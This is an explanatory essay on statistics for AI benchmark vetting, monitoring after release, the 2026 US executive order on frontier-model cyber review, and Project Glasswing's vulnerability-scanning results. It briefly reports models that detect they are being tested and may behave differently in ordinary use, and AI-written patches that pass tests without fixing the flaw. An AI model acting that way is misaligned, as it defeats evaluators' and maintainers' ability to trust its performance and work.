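Treating the runs as independent happens to work for the model with equal chances on every question. For Heron, it gives an interval that is too wide for the fixed benchmark and much too narrow for the wider set. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a study of repeated coding tests that found the same pattern in real data. The pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. Models tend to solve a given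 problem either nearly always or nearly never, which puts many real benchmarks closer to Heron's column.

Because W is already zero in Heron's case, even a thousand runs per question would leave the interval at ±9.6 points. The testers need more questions. If Heron kept scoring 60%, they would need 369 in total to bring the top of the interval just below 65%. Hacking benchmarks are often much smaller. Cybench has 40 challenges, and the upgraded Sonnet's 32.5% on it in 2024 has an interval of roughly ±15 points by the same method.

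The example also oversimplifies by assuming that Heron always fails the 40 questions. Real testers would know only that it had failed each of them ten times. A model that solves a task once in 20 attempts on average will still fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Ye shows that when some problems remain unsolved, the data can give a lower limit for the share that a model could ever solve, but hardly any useful upper limit. The upper limit is the one that matters for hacking, because attackers can try again.

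NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, lets evaluators choose between accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy on the wider set of tasks, and notes that they often want to generalise beyond their questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking whether a new version of Heron does better than the old one on the same tasks. An official judging the danger of a release would naturally use the wider set, because attackers will not restrict themselves to the 100 tasks that testers chose. The official could still write a clear rule about the fixed benchmark ("restrict any model that solves 65 of these 100 tasks") and apply it with certainty, but someone would have to show separately that those 100 tasks are a good guide to the danger.

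The ±9.6 points do not settle that either. The formula assumes that the questions are roughly a random sample from the wider set, but testers take hacking challenges from competitions or write ones that a program can score, rather than drawing them at random from all the attacks people might attempt. If the collection leaves out an important kind of attack, the interval does not account for the omission.

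### The mixed model and the test on 22 systems

Keller and colleagues' main proposal is to analyse benchmark results with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that other sciences have used for a long time. In a standard form, suited to several AI models that answer the same questions, it is:

Yᵢⱼᵣ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ)

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + βᵢ − dⱼ, where dⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The symbols have these meanings:

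- Yᵢⱼᵣ is the result when AI model i attempts question j on run r: 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure.
- pᵢⱼ is the chance that AI model i passes question j. "Bernoulli" means that each result is like a toss of a coin that lands on "pass" with that chance.
- log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) is the natural logarithm of the odds of a pass. It can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so the right-hand side can never produce a chance below 0 or above 1.
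- α is the baseline, the log-odds that a chosen reference model passes a question of average difficulty.
- βᵢ is the difference in ability between AI model i and the reference model, whose own βᵢ is zero.
- dⱼ is the difficulty of question j, positive for a hard question and negative for an easy one.
- σ² is the variance of the difficulties, which are assumed to follow a bell curve centred on zero.

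Statisticians call the method "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects. The abilities βᵢ are fixed effects, estimated separately for each AI model under test. The difficulties dⱼ are random effects, treated as draws from a wider population of questions, which lets the method estimate generalised accuracy.

If α + βᵢ is 0.4 for an AI model, its chance of passing a question of average difficulty is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. The chance falls to 17% on a hard question with dⱼ = 2 and rises to 92% on an easy one with dⱼ = −2. To get generalised accuracy, the analyst averages the chance of passing over the whole bell curve of difficulty. If σ is 2, the average is about 56%, a little lower than the chance on a question of average difficulty.

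Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models, using the common benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). None of these benchmarks tests for dangerous abilities, so the study is evidence about statistical methods and not about risk.

On GPQA-Diamond, the different methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but different intervals. The common formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. It made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide, because it treats differences between fixed questions as noise. For generalised accuracy the formula was valid but gave the widest intervals. Repeating each question narrowed these intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of AI models differed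 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In such a pair, one model may be better on those 198 questions, but there is no good evidence that it is better at science questions of that kind.

Chemistry questions had higher estimated difficulty for the 22 AI models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. NIST suggests that people and AI models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either would be a problem for vetting, where testers like to describe results in human terms. UK AISI, for example, rates its hacking challenges as "technical non-expert" or "apprentice", although the GPQA-Diamond result does not show that those ratings are wrong.

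Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why the variances B and W are worth reporting, because results with the same average can vary in different ways. A set of the AI models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables of data, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Their results on the table problems varied more between questions, but less from run to run within each question, than their results on the fallacies.

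The mixed model gives more precise estimates but requires more assumptions. The form above assumes that each question has one difficulty that applies to every AI model, and that the difficulties follow a bell curve. A hacking benchmark with many trivial tasks, many nearly impossible ones and few in between would not fit the bell curve well. NIST's favourable result holds when the mixed model is well specified, and analysts can check only some of the assumptions.

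NIST describes mixed models as uncommon among AI evaluators, though several later papers use them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own random effect to account for repeated runs. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models' yes-or-no answers to questions about 200 research papers, and treats the papers as the random effect. It reports no strong evidence that four of the language models differed from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In vetting, people could easily misread such a finding as evidence that a new model is as safe as one already judged safe, when a small or noisy test will often fail to detect a difference.

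### Monitoring after release

Even with good statistics, a test before release takes place in controlled conditions. Some models can detect that they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), therefore examines what happens after release. It is a survey of problems rather than a manual. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Four of the eight authors had left NIST before it was published.

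They sorted monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its output is good |
| Security | Where it is open to attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines |
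| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects help people to flourish |

Security, the topic closest to vetting, made up a larger share of the published literature than of the workshop discussions, where participants talked more about human factors. Participants often lacked basic guidance. One, for example, did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability. According to the literature, incident databases each apply their own criteria, and there is no central body to receive reports.

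Other obstacles come from the way companies supply AI. A developer may not know how its model is used unless the business that built a product on it monitors that use and reports back. Activity logs can contain personal data, and a company's privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing them. Competition also discourages firms from spending money on oversight or revealing what they find. People who review a system's output by hand may not keep up as the number of users grows.

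Rao and colleagues do not rank these problems by severity, and their counts of workshop quotations show what participants talked about, not how often the problems occur. The survey still implies a problem for vetting. If Heron passed its tests because the testers missed something, monitoring would be the natural way to find out, but monitoring had no trusted standards in 2026.

### Where to set the threshold, and what to do above it

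Using all three documents, a tester could run a benchmark carefully and state how uncertain the result is, but would still not know what score should cause alarm. The 65% in Heron's example is arbitrary. To justify a real threshold, someone would need evidence that models above it enable substantially more harm than models below it, and would have to decide how much harm is tolerable. Better statistics can make the estimate of a score more precise, but can't provide that evidence or settle that decision.

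Heron's generalised accuracy is 60% ± 9.6 points, a range that includes the 65% threshold, so the decision depends on the burden of proof. An agency that requires proof of safety would hold the model back until the whole interval lay below the threshold, while one that requires proof of danger would allow its release unless the whole interval lay above it. Neither agency would be making a statistical mistake. The choice between these standards depends on whether it is worse to delay a harmless model or to release a dangerous one, and NIST does not make that choice in its documents.

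The draft methods also do not specify what should happen when a model passes a threshold. The Princeton University researchers suggested that reliability thresholds could inform decisions to deploy AI, much as aircraft systems must meet reliability targets matched to the consequences of failure before they enter service. NFHA and its co-signers wanted recommended courses of action for a system that proves harmful or unfit for its purpose. The same gap exists after release. A participant in the 2025 workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

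## April to June 2026: the Mythos model and an executive order with two tracks

NIST's documents of early 2026 did not specify what should happen when testing shows that a model is dangerous. Anthropic faced that decision on 7 April with its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public, though no US law or agency required this. Within two months the White House issued an executive order on assessing such models, although the administration had taken office promising to leave AI developers alone.

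### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the model, describes a large jump in hacking ability. In tests, the model found "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploited them without human help. Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

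Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that were to scan their own and open-source software. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

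Anthropic's own written rules did not require it to withhold the model either. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it assesses and handles catastrophic risks. Outside groups, some of them government organisations, had tested the model for risks including hacking and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic considered their results, but the decision was the company's own judgement, and nobody could have predicted it from a published threshold.

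The judgement was based largely on the risk of hacking. Anthropic thought the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone, though it attached "substantial uncertainty" to that. The restriction was meant to be temporary. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first and then release models of Mythos's class more widely, which it did with Fable 5 in June.

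### The White House changes course

The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because Anthropic wanted a contract that barred its models from use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Mythos made it hard for the administration to avoid dealing with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to SecurityWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order That Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos for itself.

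The White House told Anthropic that it objected to the company's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons, security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied the second in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said it was still talking to the government about bringing in more parties. Anthropic added another 150 organisations at the start of June.

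Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. Tests by OpenAI and UK AISI suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, and OpenAI was giving it to a wider circle of partners, but the government did not scrutinise that expansion in the same way. Government control over releases is hard to defend when it applies to one company and has no written rules.

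By early May officials were discussing several sets of rules. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI models before federal, state or local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said this work began before Mythos, so the model may have sped up a policy change already under way. Officials were also considering an executive order on all new models, and one option was a formal government review. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

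Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, went furthest in public, suggesting a licensing system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the tests of a new drug before anyone may sell it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. After that, the open questions were how a voluntary scheme should work and which agency should run it.

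### The agreements of 5 May

On 5 May the Commerce centre extended its existing voluntary scheme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, so the centre could now test models from five developers before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of leading unreleased models. NIST did not list the models or give any results.

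Developers often gave the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it could measure capability. Evaluators from other agencies could take part. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had made the centre industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

Kahn, drawing on the Washington Post, describes a heated dispute in which the Commerce Department tried to keep its lead on testing while the intelligence agencies competed for it. The centre had done the work for almost two years and had the developers' agreement, but its staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the security agencies' hacking expertise. Gold and Holmes report in *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I.* that the announcement of the new agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 21 May. They give no reason for the removal, and the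 text is available on NIST's site.

### The order that Trump did not sign

The draft order gave the NSA the leading role in assessing hacking ability. It let developers give the government access to their most capable hacking models for up to 90 days, though some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. The length of this period matters because new models come out so often. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If all six had gone through a full 90-day review, testers would have had about six models to review at any one time. With 30-day reviews they would have had two, and with 14-day reviews about one.

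Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters. He also said he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

Most accounts credit David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March, with stopping the order. He had attended briefings on it that week and indicated that he would not oppose it, but then told Trump that voluntary review would work as licensing in practice, that it would slow American companies down, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. According to press accounts summarised by Kahn, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called the president. Musk denied having stopped the order, as the title of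 The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order? Musk says it wasn't him* (2026) indicates. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the leaked draft in full, cites a report that offers another explanation, which is that the companies' chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies.

Neither the industry nor Trump's supporters were united behind Sacks. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump in a letter that week to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so its figures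 deserve some caution, but the margins are wide.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that opponents of the draft had misjudged their own interests. Without an order, they argued, the government would still get involved with powerful models, but privately and on terms that varied by case. And after a serious attack, a White House under pressure would improvise something much harsher.

On 2 June Trump signed the order after all, without a ceremony and with the access period shortened to 30 days. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, found one other notable change, which was that the agencies now had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The draft had named only the director. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle of delaying the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was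 signed anyway". Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

### The clearinghouse and the framework compared

Most of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences. The two programmes that involve AI companies directly are in section 2(d), which creates the clearinghouse for cooperative scanning, and in section 3, which provides for the classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access to models. The White House text sets them up as follows:

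| | Section 2(d): clearinghouse | Section 3: benchmark and voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Object inspected | Software, with no limit to particular sectors or programs | AI models, including those still under development |
| Lead agency | Treasury, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | Treasury, the NSA and CISA together; the NSA Director makes the key determination |
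| Risks covered | Software vulnerabilities | "Advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Trigger | None stated; AI companies and infrastructure operators join voluntarily | A developer asks whether its model qualifies |
| Timing | In place within 30 days; no deadline for a scan or a patch | In place within 60 days; then up to 30 days of access before release to other trusted partners |
| Output | Confirmed flaws, an order of priority and patches | A designation as a covered frontier model, and a choice of trusted partners |
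| Consequence | Nobody has to write or install a patch | Nobody has to delay, restrict or change a release |
| Publicity | No rule on what to publish | Classified benchmark; assessments go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

Gold and Holmes confused the two tracks when they said the clearinghouse was for finding and fixing vulnerabilities "in the unreleased AI models". It is for finding and fixing them in other people's software.

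Frazier and Rozenshtein found no clear reason for the Treasury, rather than CISA or NIST, to lead on either track. They suggested that the choice reflected Bessent's large role in the response to Mythos.

The order connects the programmes in one place, section 2(c), which instructs CISA to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, calculates the deadlines as 2 July for section 2 and 1 August for the benchmark and framework. CISA's deadline for arranging access to covered frontier models therefore fell a month before the deadline for deciding which models were covered.

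The stated purpose of giving trusted partners early access is also defensive, to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". As written, section 3 is mostly a way to find out which models defenders should have first, and the text never describes the assessment as a way to decide whether the public should get a model. It still makes sense to call the arrangement vetting, because the government may learn things that bear on that decision and a developer may act on them.

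### A threshold for hacking alone

Section 3(a) covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order doesn't mention biology or chemistry. Suppose Heron is mediocre at hacking but gives excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus. Its developer could ask the government for a determination and be told, correctly under the order, that Heron is not covered, without hearing anything about the virus.

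That leaves biological and chemical risks to the Commerce centre's separate agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, expects the centre to play a meaningful part in reviews under the order as well. But a developer can decline either scheme, and the agreements cover only the companies that signed them. Five large US developers had signed by June. If a sixth company built Heron, no federal programme described in the order would test the model on virology.

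One reason to start with hacking is that Mythos had already shown the danger in practice. Testers can also often score a hacking test by whether the attack worked. And a month of warning gives defenders time to patch software, but not to immunize people against a biological threat. However, people may mistake "not a covered frontier model" for a finding that a model is safe in general, when it only means that the model fell below the threshold for hacking.

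The order leaves the threshold to the agencies. Sacks wrote that those involved in the discussions had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and to leave out small updates such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The signed text contains no such limit, and a step-change is hard to express as a threshold. If the NSA fixes a level of ability, ordinary updates will eventually reach it and most new frontier models will be covered, which could give the testers more models than they can handle. If it raises the level each time the best models improve, a model as dangerous as Mythos will eventually fall below it, which makes sense only if defenders have by then repaired the vulnerabilities such a model could exploit.

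### When the 30 days run

Under section 3(b), the 30 days come before release "to other trusted partners", and the word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. Many reports instead place the 30 days before general release. The Associated Press story in SecurityWeek puts them before "public release", and Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* puts them before companies release the models "more widely". The law firm Fenwick's note *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) gives both versions.

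The difference affects how much of a head start defenders get. Suppose Heron's developer gives the government access on 1 September, and the government uses all 30 days. Under the order's wording, trusted partners get Heron on 1 October, and the public gets it on a later date the developer chooses. If the 30 days ran up to public release instead, everyone could have Heron on 1 October, and the hospital vendor would get a head start only if it received the model during the government's 30 days. The actual wording is better for defenders, but it sets no minimum gap between partners' access and public release, so a developer could publish the model a day after giving it to partners.

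The wording also makes defenders wait while the government reviews a model. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February, and by 7 April many of the Glasswing partners had been using it for several weeks. A full 30-day review starting on 24 February would have ended on 26 March, probably after some partners got the model, and a full 90-day review would have ended on 25 May. Sacks argued that 30 days let companies take part "without delaying new model releases". That may be true of the public release of most models, but a review of a model like Mythos would have delayed the organisations that were patching software. The 30 days are a maximum, so the agencies could avoid this delay by finishing early.

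### What section 3(c) rules out

The administration and its supporters most often quote section 3(c), which disclaims any licensing requirement. The clause refers only to "this section", so it prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence but does not forbid them to require one under another law. Sacks therefore overstated the order's effect when he wrote that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime.

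Section 5(a) supports the same conclusion because it preserves whatever authority agencies have under existing law. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the signing, and section 3(c) did not prevent this. A later president could also replace the order, as Trump replaced Biden's. Sacks's original worry that a voluntary procedure might become compulsory was therefore reasonable, and the clause meant to address it offers little protection.

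A developer would also struggle to enforce the promise. Under Section 5(c), a standard provision in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an official hinted that a company's federal contracts depended on its "voluntary" participation, the company would need some other legal ground to object. Davis Wright Tremaine raises the related possibility that the government will use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers.

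The order also does not specify what happens after a bad result. Even if Heron far exceeds the threshold, the order sets out no step after the choice of trusted partners. It does not provide for a recommendation to the developer, a second test after the developer improves the safeguards, or a warning to the public. The government is therefore in much the same position on release decisions as the Commerce centre was in 2024, when its staff could only tell Anthropic what they had found.

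The order gives the centre a small role. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the benchmark and the framework. The NSA Director must consult several officials on the determination: the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. The order does not require consultation with NIST at that stage, although the agency has the most published experience of testing frontier models.

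### The case for a voluntary design

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with the administration's partnership with private companies. It argues that these companies lead the world in AI and that the government should work with them and "not stifle them". The White House science office also wrote, in a post quoted by NewsBusters, that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

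Trump's concern about China is another argument against compulsory review, which would delay the American developers it covered while Chinese companies could release models whenever they liked. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accepted that a long review is a real disadvantage in a fast race, and that someone could sincerely think the security gain too small to justify it.

There is also some evidence that companies cooperate without compulsion. Anthropic withheld Mythos on its own initiative, and the Commerce centre had carried out its 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements. Voluntary cooperation may even give testers more than a legal duty would, because a company that wants the tests to succeed can supply a model without safeguards and explain how to get the best results from it, while a company acting under compulsion may do only what its lawyers advise.

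However, the government seems to have wanted less of that help. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026), a former federal official said that earlier tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. Agencies now felt ready to examine models themselves, though they would still need developers to provide them.

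The evidence of cooperation comes from companies that chose to cooperate, so it is weak evidence of whether the next company will. A developer that takes part may release its model later than a rival that does not, which puts the more careful firms at a disadvantage. This matters less while only a few large companies can build a model like Mythos and all of them want good relations with Washington. It would matter more if a smaller firm caught up, or if a large one were falling behind and needed a quick release.

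The order also did not end informal control. In late June, a month before the framework was due, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners that the government had approved first, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). *The problem with US AI policy* (Nusca, 2026) quotes a July interview in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said, "Without rules, businesses can't plan." Microsoft had shown it was willing to work with the government by signing one of the May agreements. The strongest argument for a voluntary design is that it spares companies delay and uncertainty, but this one did not reliably prevent either in its first weeks.

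### The NSA's double role

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan Liu, objected that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a given model meets it. Nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake. The objection would also apply to a compulsory scheme.

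The order's wording is a little looser than this. Section 3(a) instructs the agencies to determine the threshold and leaves "such a determination" to the NSA Director. Read strictly, that covers only the threshold. Under section 3(b), developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model qualifies, and the order does not specify which official answers. Most readers, including the lawyers at Morrison Foerster, take the NSA Director to make both decisions, and the order names no one else who could make the second. The Director must also consult several other officials, all of whom work for the same president.

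If the NSA sets the threshold too high, Heron could fall below it despite being dangerous. Its developer would then release it, and outsiders would learn of the error only from the attacks that followed. A threshold set too low would make companies spend weeks on reviews of harmless models. Because the benchmark is classified, outside researchers cannot rerun it to catch either mistake, and the developer may not know how close its model came to the threshold.

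The double role is also open to misuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told SecurityWeek that the Director's discretion was a "dangerous precedent". He feared that the government could use this discretion against companies it is in dispute with, such as Anthropic. His fear had some basis, because the White House had already treated Anthropic's Mythos more strictly than OpenAI's comparable model. The NSA is also an intelligence agency, with its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality and use, but leaves their content to the framework.

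In the NSA's defence, few other bodies know as much about what skilled state hackers can do. Publishing the tasks would also help attackers and developers who wanted to train their models to pass. A mistaken designation does limited harm as long as participation is voluntary and the designation creates no duties, but this would no longer be true if Congress or a later president attached binding consequences to it.

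Liu proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The NSA could still keep the benchmark secret and make the final decision. The published criteria would help companies tell whether they qualify for early access to a model like Heron. That access is very valuable to companies that sell software or security services, but in October there were still no public criteria for getting it, and the vendor whose program several hundred hospitals use could not tell whether it qualified.

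## April to December 2026: what cooperative scanning has found and fixed

The organisations that got early access have been scanning software since the spring. Project Glasswing has the fullest public record, because Anthropic publishes running totals for the project's work on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 suspected flaws and 629 patches.

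### From suspected flaw to installed patch

Glasswing's partners chose to scan their own products, and Anthropic chose more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet relies on. A model reads the code and lists possible flaws. This step used to need scarce experts but now mainly needs computing power. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

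A person then has to confirm each candidate. Anthropic has hired six outside security firms to do this. They reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six of the total, and found 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". The reviewers also lowered many of the model's severity ratings. By May they had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 of them high or critical.

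Next, CISA's analysts check for duplicates by searching old cases and the public catalogue of known flaws, whose entries are called CVEs, according to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026). They open a case and put the finder in touch with the vendor only after this search. AI can speed up the comparison, but one bug can look like two when a model reaches it by different routes.

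The finder tells the maintainer privately, since publishing a flaw before it is patched mostly helps attackers. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. Changing the details would change the hash, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic has not rewritten them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier had complained that Anthropic withheld its evidence and asked for trust. The hashes address part of that complaint, but they cannot show that a secret flaw is real or serious.

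The maintainer then writes and tests a patch. AI can draft one, though not reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex real flaws. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's other behaviour unchanged. Few patches met both conditions. The models often closed some routes but missed others, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Six hard cases are a poor guide to routine repairs, and newer models have since replaced both. Still, a maintainer would be unwise to accept an AI-written patch without reading it.

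A finished patch still has to reach users. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers have patched it, but manufacturers must build the new version into their products and owners must install the update. Anthropic warns that the patches in its count may not be widely installed. The count doesn't measure how many machines run the repaired code, which is what matters most to the hospitals.

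### What Glasswing has found and fixed

About 150 organisations joined the original 50 in June. They are spread across more than 15 countries and sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported in October that Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers of access. The Cyber Verification Program had let security professionals use Anthropic's models without some of the safeguards against hacking.

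Anthropic says the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Outsiders can check little of this because, as *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out, Anthropic's public records do not include flaws that partners find and quietly patch in their own products.

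The open-source totals are easier to follow. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, has a copy of the May figures for reports and patches.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch has doubled, but the backlog of unpatched ones has tripled. Some of that backlog may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Anthropic also says that it and its contractors have confirmed many more flaws than they have had time to report.

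A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower count of fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, checked the status of each entry in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of individual findings, and found only 217 marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that 4,866 others had gone to maintainers, so by this count about 4% of the reported flaws were fixed.

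Both 217 and 629 are Anthropic's numbers. The ledger reveals details only when a finding's disclosure window closes, so recent patches may be missing from it. But delay can't explain the whole gap, because VulnCheck noted in September that Anthropic was already claiming 421 patches, and most of those should have passed the usual 45 days by November. However, VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic in 2026, and vendors usually publish a CVE when they have a fix, so 217 looks too low. The 12% is probably closer to the truth, although outsiders cannot trace most of the patches behind it.

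Anthropic's definitions undercut two further conclusions that VulnCheck drew. Because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, VulnCheck inferred that repairs had stalled, but Anthropic's wider count rose by 208 in about the same period. VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), however, defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings. An earlier VulnCheck post had better evidence that others were fixing flaws first, as it listed patches that predated Anthropic's reports.

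Its doubts about the 94.2% are stronger. That rate covers only the candidates that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts bugs as valid even if somebody had already reported them or the maintainer does not intend to fix them. The results were very different for the data-transfer tool curl, whose maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could examine, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine open. Programmers have searched curl's code for years, so new bugs there may be unusually hard to find. The false alarms still took up a maintainer's time, and since late October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it was getting so many.

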